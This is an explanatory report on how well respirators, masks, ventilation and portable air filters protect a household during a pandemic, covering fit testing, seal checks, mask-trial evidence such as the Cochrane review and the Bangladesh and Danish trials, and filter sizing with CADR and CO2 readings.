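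To estimate its risk, a household needs the average share of pathogen that gets into its respirators, much of which comes from a few bad fits. If Lawrence and colleagues' results follow the lognormal curve they used to estimate the low end, elastomeric respirators without fit testing cut the average dose about 22-fold, and disposable ones about 11-fold. If respirators cut both the pathogen workers inhale and the pathogen they exhale into the room 22-fold, the workers in RAND's plan would need about 200 air changes an hour instead of 2.5, so the plan depends on good fit as much as on having enough masks.

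### Fit tests and training

In a taste test, the wearer wears the mask under a hood, and a tester sprays in a sweet or bitter mist. If the wearer tastes it, the mask leaks. A particle counter measures the fit factor, which is the ratio of the particle concentration outside the mask to that inside. A half-mask must reach 100 to pass, well above its assigned protection factor of 10.

Several households could share a taste-test kit. The tester should first check that each person can taste the mist without a mask, since some people can't. In Lawrence and colleagues' study, each fit-test method rejected about half of the adequate fits. Passing is therefore more informative than failing, although a few respirator models gave poor protection to people who had passed a taste test.

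Pompeii, Kraft and colleagues (2020), in *Training and Fit Testing of Health Care Personnel*, tested whether hospitals could introduce elastomeric respirators quickly in an outbreak. They fit-tested 153 health workers and trained them with a nine-minute video. On the first attempt, 92 per cent of the elastomeric group passed, compared with 88.5 per cent of the N95 group. Everyone passed by the third attempt, and testing averaged just under seven minutes in both groups.

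The elastomeric group also practised inspecting, wearing, removing and disinfecting their masks. They scored 72 out of 78 on the first try and 77.4 on the third. Cleaning was among their weakest areas at first. Very few participants had worn an elastomeric before, but 87 per cent had at least a year's experience with some kind of respirator, and trainers corrected their mistakes. The study shows that people can learn to use these masks in minutes with good instruction, but it is weaker evidence that someone could do so alone at home with a new mask and a leaflet.

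### Untrained members of the public

Studies of the public have had worse results. Bagheri Hosseinabadi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *N95 filtering facepiece respirator fit assessment outcomes by gender, age, race*, tested how well one model of disposable N95 fitted 384 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair. Staff showed the visitors how to put it on but did not teach them to check the seal. Half of the women passed, compared with 37 per cent of men without facial hair and 15.5 per cent of men with it.

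*Fit testing respirators for public health medical emergencies* (2010) reports on 35 inexperienced people who put on two N95 models without help. Average fit factors were 19 to 28, and fewer than a quarter reached 100, although most people reached 10 most of the time. Respirators leaked in 80 per cent of tests, most often at the chin when people moved their heads up and down.

Many New Orleans residents had recent practice with respirators from cleaning mouldy homes after Hurricane Katrina. For *Respirator Donning in Post-Hurricane New Orleans* (2007), Cummings, Cox-Ganser and colleagues asked 538 residents to put on an N95, and only 24 per cent did it properly. Among those who made errors, 71 per cent left the nose clip loose and 22 per cent wore the mask upside down. Only 12 people looked at the instructions. Fifty-eight per cent of those who had ever had a fit test put the mask on properly,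 compared with 18 per cent of everyone else.

These three studies used disposable respirators. Most elastomerics have no nose clip to shape, so wearers avoid the most common mistake, but they still have to choose a size and adjust the straps. Lawrence and colleagues' results without fit testing probably somewhat overstate how well the public would do with elastomerics, because the volunteers received a size based on face measurements and checked the seal every time.

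People who buy several disposable models may still not find one that fits. In *Fitting Characteristics of N95 Filtering-Facepiece Respirators Used Widely in China*, 27 of 50 adults failed the fit test in all ten models they tried. At least 10 to 15 per cent of health workers can't get a suitable fit from the available N95s, according to a position paper by surgeons from the Canadian Society of Otolaryngology. These people may get one from an elastomeric respirator.

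### Seal checks, beards, glasses and children

Wearers should check the seal every time they put on a respirator. To check an elastomeric respirator, the wearer covers the filters with both palms and breathes in, which should pull the facepiece slightly towards the face. The wearer then covers the exhalation valve and breathes out gently, feeling for air at the edges. People with small hands may struggle to cover the filters.

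Seal checks catch large leaks. James Johnson, a witness in the OSHA proceedings, tried four elastomeric respirators. Three passed a seal check and had fit factors of at least 1,500, while the fourth clearly failed the check and had a fit factor below 100.

Smaller leaks are harder to notice. In two hospital studies that Fakherpour and colleagues reviewed, seal checks caught only about a third of the N95s that failed a fit test. *Comparing the fit of N95, KN95, surgical, and cloth face masks* found that its seven participants routinely believed poorly fitting respirators fitted well. A seal check is more useful for catching a twisted strap on a mask that has already passed a fit test than for choosing a mask.

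Beards are a more serious problem than poor technique. None of the 25 men with full beards at the state fair passed the fit test, and 13 of them had fit factors below 25. Stubble also lets air through, so men should shave before relying on a tight-fitting mask. A powered respirator with a loose hood is the main alternative for someone who can't shave.

Ordinary glasses can interfere with a half-mask's fit over the nose, so wearers should have them on during the fit test. The arms of glasses break the seal of a full-face mask, so people who wear glasses need a special lens insert instead.

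Among people aged 12 to 19 at the fair, 57 per cent passed, the best result of any age group. Most of them were 15 to 17, so the result does not apply to small children. American approval covers workplace respirators, which manufacturers size for adults, so parents may find no approved mask that seals on a young child. Children under two should not wear a mask, so their protection has to come mainly from cleaner air and from respirators on their caregivers.

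### Wearing and looking after a respirator

P100 filters are harder to breathe through than N95 filters. OSHA cites figures from two manufacturers that show a resistance of about 10 to 12 millimetres of water for N95 respirators and 17 to 24 for P100s. The older American limit was 30. Some specialists worried that the extra effort would draw more air in around the edges. In an experiment by 3M, which makes respirators, leakage did not increase with resistance among people whose fit factor was at least 100. People with heart or lung disease should ask a doctor before they buy, because they may need a powered respirator.

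Physical work can break a respirator's seal. In *Effectiveness of Elastomeric Half-Mask Respirators vs N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, Barros, Sifri and colleagues (2021) had 100 hospital staff perform chest compressions on a dummy for up to two minutes in a bitter mist. Eighteen of the 64 people wearing N95s tasted the mist, compared with none of the 36 wearing elastomerics. The researchers did not assign the masks at random, and the hospital had reprocessed some of the N95s for reuse. Even so, the difference is large enough to favour elastomerics for heavy tasks, such as lifting a sick relative.

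Edirisooriya and Haas (2023) note in *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate* that users also complain of muffled speech, irritated skin and moisture inside the mask. Eating and drinking break the seal, so a carer should save them for breaks in cleaner air. Wearing the mask at home for an hour or two shows whether someone can tolerate it and be understood through it.

After use, the wearer should remove the filters, wash the facepiece in warm soapy water and let it dry. Washing can ruin the filters, and alcohol can strip the charge from their fibres. Filters in hard plastic cases are easier to wipe down than soft discs. Virus particles are too few and too small to clog a filter, so a pair can last for weeks or months in ordinary indoor air. Filters need replacing when they are wet, damaged or visibly dirty, or when breathing becomes harder.

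Storage life depends on the model. Many disposables carry an expiry date about five years after manufacture, partly because their straps weaken, but most of the expired N95s that US officials tested from government stockpiles in 2020 still met the filtration standard. Rubber can crack or lose its shape, so elastomeric respirators should be stored uncrushed in a cool, dark place. Owners also need to check the manufacturer's date on unopened filters.

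In the United States, half-face elastomeric respirators have typically cost $15 to $40 in recent years, and a pair of P100 filters about $10 to $15. Disposable N95s cost around a dollar each. Full-face masks usually cost $100 to $250, and powered respirators range from several hundred dollars to well over $1,000. In an outbreak, prices rise sharply and masks may be unavailable.

### Valves and exhaled breath

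Exhalation valves let out unfiltered breath, but they also make breathing easier and keep the mask drier. According to Edirisooriya and Haas, every elastomeric respirator on the market before COVID-19 had one. Manufacturers have since introduced some models without a valve and others with a filter over it. These changes protect other people but don't affect the wearer's protection.

A healthy carer can therefore use a valved mask, but the patient and anyone unsure whether they are infected should wear a respirator that filters exhaled breath. Surgeons sometimes put a surgical mask over the valve, which catches some of the outgoing particles but is no substitute for a fitted filter. Most powered respirators also release exhaled air unfiltered.

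Lai, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Relative efficacy of masks and respirators as source control*, measured virus in the breath of 44 people with COVID-19, with and without masks. A duckbill N95 reduced exhaled virus by 98 per cent, an outward factor of about 50, even though the participants had no fit test or training. It did significantly better than a KN95, a surgical mask and cloth masks.

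A mask can protect its wearer and other people to different degrees. In another study from Fakherpour and colleagues' review, a three-ply cotton mask had an average factor of 4.1 when tested on a person breathing in and 1.7 when tested on a device that simulated an infected person. The device's rigid face may explain part of the difference.

The duckbill N95's outward factor of 50 is a quarter of what RAND assumed for elastomerics. It would still be very useful to a household, because the patient's mask in the earlier two-week sickroom example needed a factor of only about 6. But the carer can't count on this protection, because a patient who is struggling to breathe, vomiting or unable to remove a mask should not wear one.

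### What to check before relying on a mask

Buyers should check the approval label first. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which approves respirators, reported in its *eNews* (2026) that it had identified 1,245 fraudulent online listings since May 2025, including 260 on everyday online marketplaces. NIOSH has also tested fraudulent P100 filters, so buyers should check replacement filters as carefully as the mask. A household can look up the approval number in NIOSH's public list and buy from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer.

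Approvals can also end. Honeywell voluntarily gave up 101 of them in 2025, according to CDC notices. A company may do this for commercial reasons, so a withdrawn approval doesn't prove that a mask is unsafe. It is a reason to check whether matching filters will stay on sale, because one manufacturer's filters often don't fit another's facepiece.

Each person needs a mask in their size that has passed a fit test on their face, with any glasses they will wear. If a test is impossible, a household should plan on a factor of about 10 or 20 rather than 200, and expect some people to get less. Someone who passes may later fail, because faces change and people forget how to adjust the straps. Nearly half of the health workers who repeated a fit test three months after passing one failed it, according to *Elastomeric respirators are safer and more sustainable alternatives to disposable N95 masks*.

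## Whether masks and respirators prevent infection in practice

A respirator that keeps out 95 per cent of particles in a laboratory prevents infection only if people wear it when they would otherwise inhale enough pathogen to fall ill. Researchers have tested this by giving masks to some people and not to others, then counting infections. The effect on infections was much smaller than the filtration measurements would suggest.

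Part of the dispute over these trials comes from treating different questions as one. A trial that hands out masks measures the effect of advising people to wear them, which is different from the effect of wearing them. A household with reusable respirators is relying on an even stricter condition, that each respirator fits well and stays on for the whole of each exposure. Very few trials have come close to testing that.

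### The Cochrane review

The case for doubt rests mainly on a review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. In *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) gathered 78 randomised trials of masks, hand-washing and other physical measures, and pooled the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means the group with more protection had 20 per cent less illness, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

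| Comparison | Outcome | Trials | People | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical masks or none, in the community | Flu-like or COVID-like illness | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) |
| Medical masks or none, in the community | Flu or COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) |
| Respirators or medical masks | Respiratory illness | 3 | 7,779 | 0.70 (0.45 to 1.10) |
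| Respirators or medical masks | Flu-like illness | 5 | 8,407 | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.03) |
| Respirators or medical masks | Flu confirmed by a laboratory | 5 | 8,407 | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.34) |

Besides the headline figure of 0.95, sceptics can point out that the ratios for respirators rise from 0.70 to 1.10 as the outcome moves from self-reported symptoms to laboratory results. Participants know which mask they are wearing, and those who trust their respirator may dismiss a mild sore throat, which would produce this pattern.

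The review also found that hand-washing programmes cut acute respiratory infections by 14 per cent, so its methods could detect a modest benefit even when many participants neglected the advice. *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections*, which separately pooled 18 mask trials, found nearly the same result for masks as the review did, with a ratio of 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11). If people will not wear masks, a sceptic can fairly count that as a failure of masks as a policy.

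Jefferson and colleagues wrote that low adherence and a high risk of bias prevented firm conclusions from their review. According to Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, the press and one of the review's own authors still took it to show that masks don't work, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief then issued a clarification. The review's confidence interval for the effect of masks on laboratory-confirmed infection runs from a 28 per cent reduction to a 42 per cent increase, which is too wide to show that masks are useless.

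### How unworn masks dilute a trial

*Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims* describes an extreme case. Over three years, researchers assigned 7,687 pilgrims in Mecca, tent by tent, to receive 50 masks each or none. Only 24.7 per cent of the mask group wore one daily, and so did 14.3 per cent of the comparison group. The trial found no protection. *Effectiveness of masking in community and healthcare settings* (2024), a Canadian synthesis of 186 studies, gives its odds ratio for laboratory-confirmed infection as 1.4 (0.9 to 2.1). (An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when few people fall ill.)

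If daily wearing had given complete protection and occasional wearing none, about 75 per cent of the mask group and 86 per cent of the comparison group would still have been unprotected, so the mask group would have had only 12 per cent fewer infections. If daily wearing had halved the risk, the ratio of infections in the mask group to those in the comparison group would have been 0.94, almost the same as Cochrane's headline figure. Few trials are large enough to distinguish that from a ratio of 1, which would mean masks had no effect.

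Low adherence is still a problem for researchers. Jia, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks*, piloted a trial with 93 pupils in an English school. The share of the mask group who wore a mask all day at school rose from 7 per cent to an average of 28 per cent. Government advice may also change behaviour too little to matter. *Effects of Face Mask Mandates on COVID-19 Transmission in 51 Countries* found that recommending masks without requiring them had no significant effect on the spread of COVID-19, although that result was based on only ten countries.

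Greenhalgh and colleagues also object that most trials counted infections only in the people who received masks. Those trials missed any benefit from source control, which matters a great deal when the infected person lives with the people at risk.

### Community trials in Bangladesh, Denmark and Norway

Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) randomised whole villages in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* so that the results would include any protection masks gave to people other than the wearer. The trial covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. In half the villages, staff gave out free surgical or cloth masks, recruited local leaders to wear them, and stopped unmasked people in public to remind them. Observers found 42.3 per cent of people wearing masks properly in those villages, compared with 13.3 per cent in the others.

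Over about two months, 7.6 per cent of adults in the mask villages reported COVID-like symptoms, compared with 8.6 per cent in the control villages. The main outcome, having both symptoms and antibodies to the virus, was about 9 per cent less common in the mask villages (ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.00). The reduction was 11 per cent with surgical masks and 6 per cent with cloth masks, though the interval for cloth masks included no effect. Among people aged 60 or over in the surgical-mask villages, the reduction was 35 per cent.

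Those figures measure the effect of promoting masks, which persuaded only 29 more people in every hundred to wear one. If the benefit came entirely from masks and grew in proportion to the number of wearers, going from no masks to universal masking would cut symptomatic infections by about 31 per cent, though given the trial's confidence interval the reduction could be between almost nothing and nearly 60 per cent. It is doubtful that the benefit came entirely from masks, because promotion also changed other habits. In the villages where masks were promoted, 29.2 per cent of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24.1 per cent in the other villages.

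Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found almost equal numbers of confirmed cases in the mask villages (1,086) and the comparison villages (1,106). The rates differed because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and only 156,938 in the comparison villages. The staff who asked for consent knew which villages would get masks, and they recorded more households as absent in the comparison villages. Using a simpler test to compare the paired villages, Chikina and colleagues found no significant difference in confirmed cases.

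Enrolment alone probably doesn't explain the result. The mask villages had 13,559 extra participants, who would have had about 90 confirmed cases at the average rate. Their enrolment could explain the whole difference only if none of them had been a confirmed case. The reporting of symptoms is a more serious weakness. Staff asked for blood samples only from people who said they had been ill, and about 60 per cent of them refused. If free masks made villagers less inclined to mention a cough, the antibody results would be biased too. The trial is modest evidence that masks helped but only weak evidence of how much.

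The Danish trial had a better outcome measure but too few infections. In the spring of 2020, Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues randomised about 6,000 adults and tested them for infection whether or not they felt ill (*Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*). Half received 50 surgical masks and a recommendation to wear them outside the home. Matthews (2021) puts adherence at 46 per cent in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 per cent) and 53 in the other group (2.1 per cent) had caught the virus. These results are consistent with anything from a 46 per cent reduction in infections to a 23 per cent increase.

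Laboratory measurements suggest how large an effect such a trial should find. In tests by Lawrence and colleagues, surgical masks had an average protection factor of 2.6, which means they cut the dose by 62 per cent. Suppose that a third of the Danish participants' exposure happened at home, where they wore no mask, and that elsewhere 46 per cent of them always wore one and the rest never did. The average dose would fall by about 19 per cent, and at low doses infections would fall by about as much. In the trial, the mask group had 18 per cent lower odds of infection. The close match is partly luck, since the share of exposure at home is a guess. But a trial that can rule out only reductions of about half or more cannot distinguish the expected benefit from none.

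*Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian trial in which 2,313 adults were asked to wear surgical masks near other people in public for two weeks and 2,262 were asked to go without. In the mask group, 8.9 per cent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 per cent in the other group, a relative reduction of about 27 per cent. For COVID-19 the odds ratio was 1.07, but the confidence interval, 0.58 to 1.98, was too wide to show whether masks raised or lowered the risk.

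The result for symptoms depends on what people chose to report. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, point out that mask wearers may have felt protected and so been less likely to attribute vague symptoms to an infection. The benefit was largest among people who already believed in masks. The dropout rate was also higher in the mask group (20.7 per cent) than in the other group (13.7 per cent), according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*. The difference in symptoms between the groups would disappear if a quarter of the dropouts in the mask group had been ill and dropouts in the other group had been ill as often as those who stayed.

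In BMJ Group's *Wearing a face mask in public spaces cuts risk*, 80 of the 155 participants who reported an adverse effect mentioned unpleasant comments from strangers or feeling silly as the only person in a mask. These problems would probably matter less in a frightening pandemic.

### Masks at home after someone falls ill

Household trials come closest to the situation a family would face. In *Face Mask Use and Control of Respiratory Virus Transmission in Households*, MacIntyre and colleagues (2009) recruited families in Sydney whose child had a fever and respiratory symptoms. Two healthy adults in each home received surgical masks, P2 respirators (almost identical to N95s) or nothing. Those given masks or respirators were supposed to wear them whenever they were in the same room as the child, but nobody had a fit test.

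*Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026), a paper on how reviewers should judge trials, reports results for 286 adults in 143 households. Flu-like illness affected 22.3 per cent of the surgical-mask group, 15.2 per cent of the respirator group and 16.0 per cent of the group without masks. Laboratory-confirmed infection was least common without masks, at 3.0 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for surgical masks and 8.7 per cent for respirators. These differences amount to only a few cases in so few households, and none of the overall comparisons was statistically significant.

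By the fifth day, only 31 per cent of the surgical-mask group and 25 per cent of the respirator group were still following the instructions. Some parents slept unmasked in the child's room, and eight hours of that would cancel most of the benefit of a perfect respirator, as the earlier calculation of wearing time shows. The adults had also lived with a feverish child before they received a mask, so some may already have been infected. The trial is therefore a poor test of respirators, but it is still evidence that tired parents may not wear protective equipment overnight if they receive it without a plan for the night.

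Masking the patient is an alternative. *Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control* (MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in Beijing that randomly assigned 245 people with flu-like illness to wear a medical mask or not, then monitored their contacts for illness. Contacts of the masked patients had fewer respiratory illnesses, but the trial was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Of the 122 patients in the comparison group, 43 wore masks anyway, which would have made any benefit look smaller.

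### Respirators and surgical masks in hospitals

Hospital staff are easier to train and supervise than families, so most trials of respirators have studied them. Ratnayake argues that Cochrane's comparison of respirators with surgical masks combined trials that tested different things. Loeb and colleagues in Ontario, and Radonovich and colleagues at American clinics, told staff to wear their respirator or surgical mask only when they were close to a patient who seemed to have a respiratory infection. In two Beijing trials by MacIntyre and colleagues, staff wore masks for their whole shift.

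| Trial | When staff wore the masks | Laboratory outcome | Surgical mask | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loeb, 2009 | Within 1 m of a feverish patient, and in high-risk procedures | Flu | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Radonovich, 2019 | Within 1.83 m of a patient with suspected infection | Flu | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| MacIntyre, 2011 | Whole shift | Any respiratory virus | 2.6% | 1.7% with fit test, 1.0% without |
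| MacIntyre, 2013 | Whole shift | Any respiratory virus | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Wearing a mask only near visibly sick patients makes sense if viruses travel mainly in large drops, as the Loeb and Radonovich teams believed. But it leaves staff exposed to airborne virus from across the ward and to infected colleagues without symptoms. If 80 per cent of a nurse's exposure happens with the mask off, a respirator with a protection factor of 10 cuts the total dose by 18 per cent, and a surgical mask with a factor of 2.6 cuts it by 12 per cent. That difference is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

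The 2013 trial is especially useful because it randomised staff between two ways of using a respirator. Respiratory illness affected 17.1 per cent of those in surgical masks, 11.8 per cent of those who wore respirators only for high-risk procedures and 7.2 per cent of those who wore them all shift. Cochrane merged the two respirator groups. Ratnayake thinks Cochrane would plausibly have found a significant advantage for respirators if it had analysed continuous use separately.

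That is fair for symptoms but not for the laboratory results. In the 2013 trial, 0.2 per cent of people in surgical masks had confirmed flu, compared with 0.4 per cent of those who wore respirators occasionally and 0.5 per cent of those who wore them continuously. These numbers are very small, but separating the groups would not have made Cochrane's flu result favour respirators. The difference for all viruses, 3.3 per cent against 2.2 per cent, was not significant either. As Ratnayake acknowledges, people who wore respirators all day may also have become more careful outside work.

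Another difficulty is that in the 2011 trial, staff who had no fit test did at least as well as staff who had one. If a good seal explained the benefit, the fit-tested staff would probably have done better. The result may be due to chance, since infections were rare in both groups. So the hospital trials suggest that wearing a respirator continuously works better than wearing one occasionally, but they fall well short of proving it.

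A later trial compared medical masks with N95s among 1,009 health workers in four countries who cared directly for COVID-19 patients. It found medical masks "non-inferior", meaning that the researchers could rule out a doubling of the infection rate with medical masks. Respirators could still be substantially better. The estimates also varied by country. *Effectiveness of N95 Mask Fit Testing* notes that in Canada the infection rate was 2.83 times as high with medical masks as with N95s, though that figure is based on very few infections.

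More recent hospital evidence favours N95 respirators but is not randomised. *Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* compared eight outbreaks in which everyone on the affected wards switched to N95s, for an average of about five days, with ten in which they wore surgical masks. After the first round of screening, further infections averaged 1.6 per outbreak with N95s and 4.0 with surgical masks. The reduction estimated with a statistical model was 72 per cent. However, the N95 outbreaks all began in August 2022 or later, while some of the others dated from early 2021, when the variants and people's immunity were different.

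### Observational studies of SARS and COVID-19

Studies of people who chose whether to wear a mask report much larger benefits. Most of the evidence on SARS in 2003 and the related disease MERS comes from hospitals. *Effectiveness of masking in community and healthcare settings* reports that 11 of 14 hospital studies found a benefit, mainly from N95s. *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* gives a pooled estimate of an 85 per cent reduction in risk (odds ratio 0.15, 0.07 to 0.34). It also reports an 87 per cent reduction in COVID-19 among residents of a Brazilian city who wore masks when they went out.

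Most of these were case-control studies, in which researchers find people who did and did not catch the disease and ask what they did beforehand. Infected people may search their memories harder for lapses, and nurses who wore respirators consistently probably also washed their hands and kept away from patients when they could. *Case-Control Study of Use of Personal Protective Measures* shows the second problem among 1,050 contacts of COVID-19 patients in Thailand. People who wore a mask throughout the contact had a lower risk than people who wore none, while those who wore one only some of the time did not. That fits the arithmetic of wearing time, but the constant wearers were also more likely to keep their distance, and the type of mask made no clear difference.

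Bias can also make masks look harmful. Elgersma, Fretheim and colleagues (2023) found in *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* that Norwegians who almost always wore a mask were 40 per cent more likely to report COVID-19 than those who almost never did. They attribute this to unmeasured differences between the groups, not to harm from masks. For instance, people who worked in crowded places may have been more likely both to wear a mask and to catch COVID-19. Unmeasured differences can also bias results in favour of masks, enough to make them look 85 per cent effective.

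Recent reviews have not settled whether masks prevent infection in practice. Crespo, Shifflett and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, report that 61 of 79 studies of COVID-19 in real settings found a benefit. However, they counted only the direction of each result, not its size or precision, so the inconclusive Danish trial would count in favour of masks. Only three of the 79 studies were randomised trials, and the agreement among the rest may reflect shared bias.

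The most relevant comparison for a household is between people who wear masks consistently and people who don't. One analysis in the Canadian synthesis, covering 35 trials and observational studies, found that high compliance was associated with less than half the odds of infection of low compliance (odds ratio 0.43, interval 0.23 to 0.82). People who comply more also tend to be more careful in other ways, so the true effect is probably smaller. Another analysis estimated a 33 per cent reduction with fit-tested N95s compared with no mask, but the interval ran from a 62 per cent reduction to a 19 per cent increase.

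### From mild infections to a lethal one

Most of the randomised evidence concerns flu, colds and COVID-19, which are usually mild. A filter catches droplets equally well however dangerous the virus inside, but its effect on infections may differ because that depends on the dose. With a protection factor of 2.6, a surgical mask worn throughout would cut the chance of infection by 58 per cent at a starting dose of 0.3 quanta, by 28 per cent at a dose of 3, and by almost nothing at 30. Trial results for surgical masks could therefore be too optimistic for a much more contagious disease. The same calculation strengthens the case for a better respirator, since a protection factor of 200 would reduce the chance of infection to 14 per cent even at a dose of 30.

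Trials are also shorter than pandemics. The Norwegian trial lasted two weeks and the Danish one a month. A measure that halves infections in a short trial will prevent fewer than half of them over a long pandemic. In the earlier example of a 1 per cent daily risk over 180 days, a mask that halved the daily risk would lower the total chance of infection only from 84 to 59 per cent. Even if a mask only delays infection, that is useful to a household waiting for a vaccine.

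People would probably wear masks more consistently against a disease that killed a large share of those infected, a point Greenhalgh and colleagues make about advice during a spreading pandemic. But fear may not be enough to keep people wearing them for months. In Bangladesh, the gap in mask wearing between villages with and without a mask campaign shrank from 29 percentage points to 10 within three to four months of the campaign's end. Abaluck and colleagues' pilot studies suggest that in-person reminders produced about two-thirds of the original increase, while text messages and verbal promises added no measurable benefit. A family may therefore do better to have one person check masks at the sickroom door than to rely on everyone's agreement to wear them.

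All these trials used disposable respirators. There appears to be no infection trial of elastomeric respirators in households. The case for them is based on measured protection factors, the assumption that people keep them on, and a model of how dose affects infection, whose inputs are uncertain for any new disease. This is reasonable evidence that they would lower the dose, but nobody has measured how many infections they would prevent in a home.

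The trials are most useful for predicting what happens when a family buys masks and does nothing else. Its infections would fall by perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and possibly not at all. A family that wears fitted respirators whenever its members are together, and sleeps in separate rooms, should do considerably better. How much better depends on how consistently it follows these measures, which it can test over a weekend before a pandemic.

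## Ventilation and portable air filters

A respirator protects people only while they wear it. Cleaner air also protects them while they eat and sleep, and it protects children too young for a mask. A household can clean the air in a room by ventilating, which replaces indoor air with outdoor air, or by running a portable filter, whose fan pushes the room's air through a mat of fibres that catches particles. One air change, meaning a roomful of clean air, gives the same protection against airborne pathogens whether it comes from ventilation or a filter.

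In winter, ventilation costs more to run than filtering because the outdoor air has to be heated. Warming 375 m³ of outdoor air an hour by 20°C takes about 2.5 kilowatts of heating, while a filter that supplies the same volume of particle-free air usually draws less than 0.1 kilowatts. But filters don't remove carbon dioxide, moisture or stove fumes, so a home with good filters still needs some fresh air.

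### Choosing a filter for a room

A filter's clean air delivery rate (CADR) is its airflow multiplied by the share of particles it catches in one pass. The table shows how many air changes per hour each of three filters would add in rooms of different sizes.

| Room | CADR of 160 m³/h | CADR of 300 m³/h | CADR of 1,200 m³/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, 30 m³ | 5.3 | 10 | 40 |
| Living room, 75 m³ | 2.1 | 4 | 16 |
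| Large lounge, 150 m³ | 1.1 | 2 | 8 |

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends aiming for at least five air changes per hour in occupied rooms. This target is practical, but meeting it does not make a room safe. In the earlier bedroom calculation, ten extra air changes per hour still left a carer with a 32 per cent chance of infection.

Manufacturers usually advertise the CADR at top speed, which is too loud for most people to tolerate for long. *Indoor air surveillance and factors associated with respiratory pathogen detection*, a Belgian study that included a nursery, used a Philips filter with a CADR of 333 m³/h in "turbo" mode but 187 m³/h on the setting chosen for the study. A 75 m³ living room needs 375 m³/h for five air changes per hour. If output falls by the same proportion, that takes one filter rated at about 670 m³/h, or two smaller ones. Two identical filters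 are only about 3 decibels louder than one, so running two on low is often quieter than running one on high.

Draughts are also a problem. *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters* (Rees, Kipping and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 148 field studies in which people ran their filters for shorter periods and on low settings, partly because they worried about temperature.

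Airflow matters more than the grade of filter. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches at least 99.97 per cent of 0.3-micrometre particles under the American standard, and a HEPA-14 filter catches slightly more. A MERV-13 filter, a grade common in heating systems, may catch only half of the smallest particles in its test, though it catches more of the larger ones. But a fan moving 600 m³ of air an hour through a filter that catches 60 per cent of particles delivers 360 m³ of clean air an hour, more than a HEPA machine moving 300 m³ an hour. Particles that get through the filter return to the room and can be caught on a later pass. A respirator needs a better filter because the wearer inhales any particles that get through.

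For the care-home trial described below, *A pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial of air filtration*, Brierley, Taylor and colleagues (2024) advised staff to keep filters at least 20 cm from walls and objects, and away from doors and windows that open to the outside. In a sickroom, a filter probably works best near the patient, where the air is dirtiest, as long as its outflow does not blow the patient's breath towards the carer. Buyers should avoid machines that produce ozone, which irritates the lungs.

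### Homemade filters

People can also build a filter by taping furnace filters to a household box fan. Dal Porto and colleagues tested a Corsi–Rosenthal box, a cube made from a fan and five MERV-13 panels, in *Characterizing the performance of a do-it-yourself (DIY) box fan air filter* (2022). They released particles into rooms of different sizes and measured how fast the concentration fell with the fan on and off. The difference between the two decay rates, multiplied by the room's volume, gives the CADR. For example, if turning on the fan raised the decay rate in a 100 m³ room from 1 to 13 per hour, the CADR would be 1,200 m³/h.

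The box delivered about 1,000 to 1,400 m³/h, depending on fan speed, and its materials cost about $70. The machines in the care-home trial cost about £260 each, plus £55 a year for electricity and £62 a year for a new filter, according to Rees, Brierley and colleagues (2026) in *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*. On the setting that staff used in shared rooms, each machine delivered 160 m³/h, so one homemade box, at roughly 1,200 m³/h, would match seven or eight of them.

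The test covered particles larger than 0.5 micrometres, and a MERV-13 filter catches fewer of the smaller ones. The box is also bulky, and it delivers less clean air if the taped joints leak. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises using fans made since 2012, which have better fire protection. A household that plans to build one needs to have the fan and filters before an outbreak, because shops may sell out in the first days.

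### What a carbon dioxide monitor shows

People breathe out carbon dioxide at a fairly steady rate and fresh air carries it away, so a monitor gives a rough measure of ventilation. A resting adult exhales about 18 litres an hour, and outdoor air contains about 430 parts per million (ppm). Once the level in a room stops rising,

fresh air per person (m³ per hour) ≈ 18,000 / (reading in ppm − 430)

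A steady carbon dioxide reading of 1,000 ppm means each person gets about 32 m³ of outdoor air an hour, and a reading of 2,000 ppm means about 11 m³. These figures are approximate because children and people at rest produce less carbon dioxide than adults who are moving around.

In a room with half an air change an hour, carbon dioxide takes about six hours to reach 95 per cent of its steady level, so a reading taken half an hour after guests arrive will make the ventilation look much better than it is. A gas stove makes the ventilation look worse than it is because it adds carbon dioxide.

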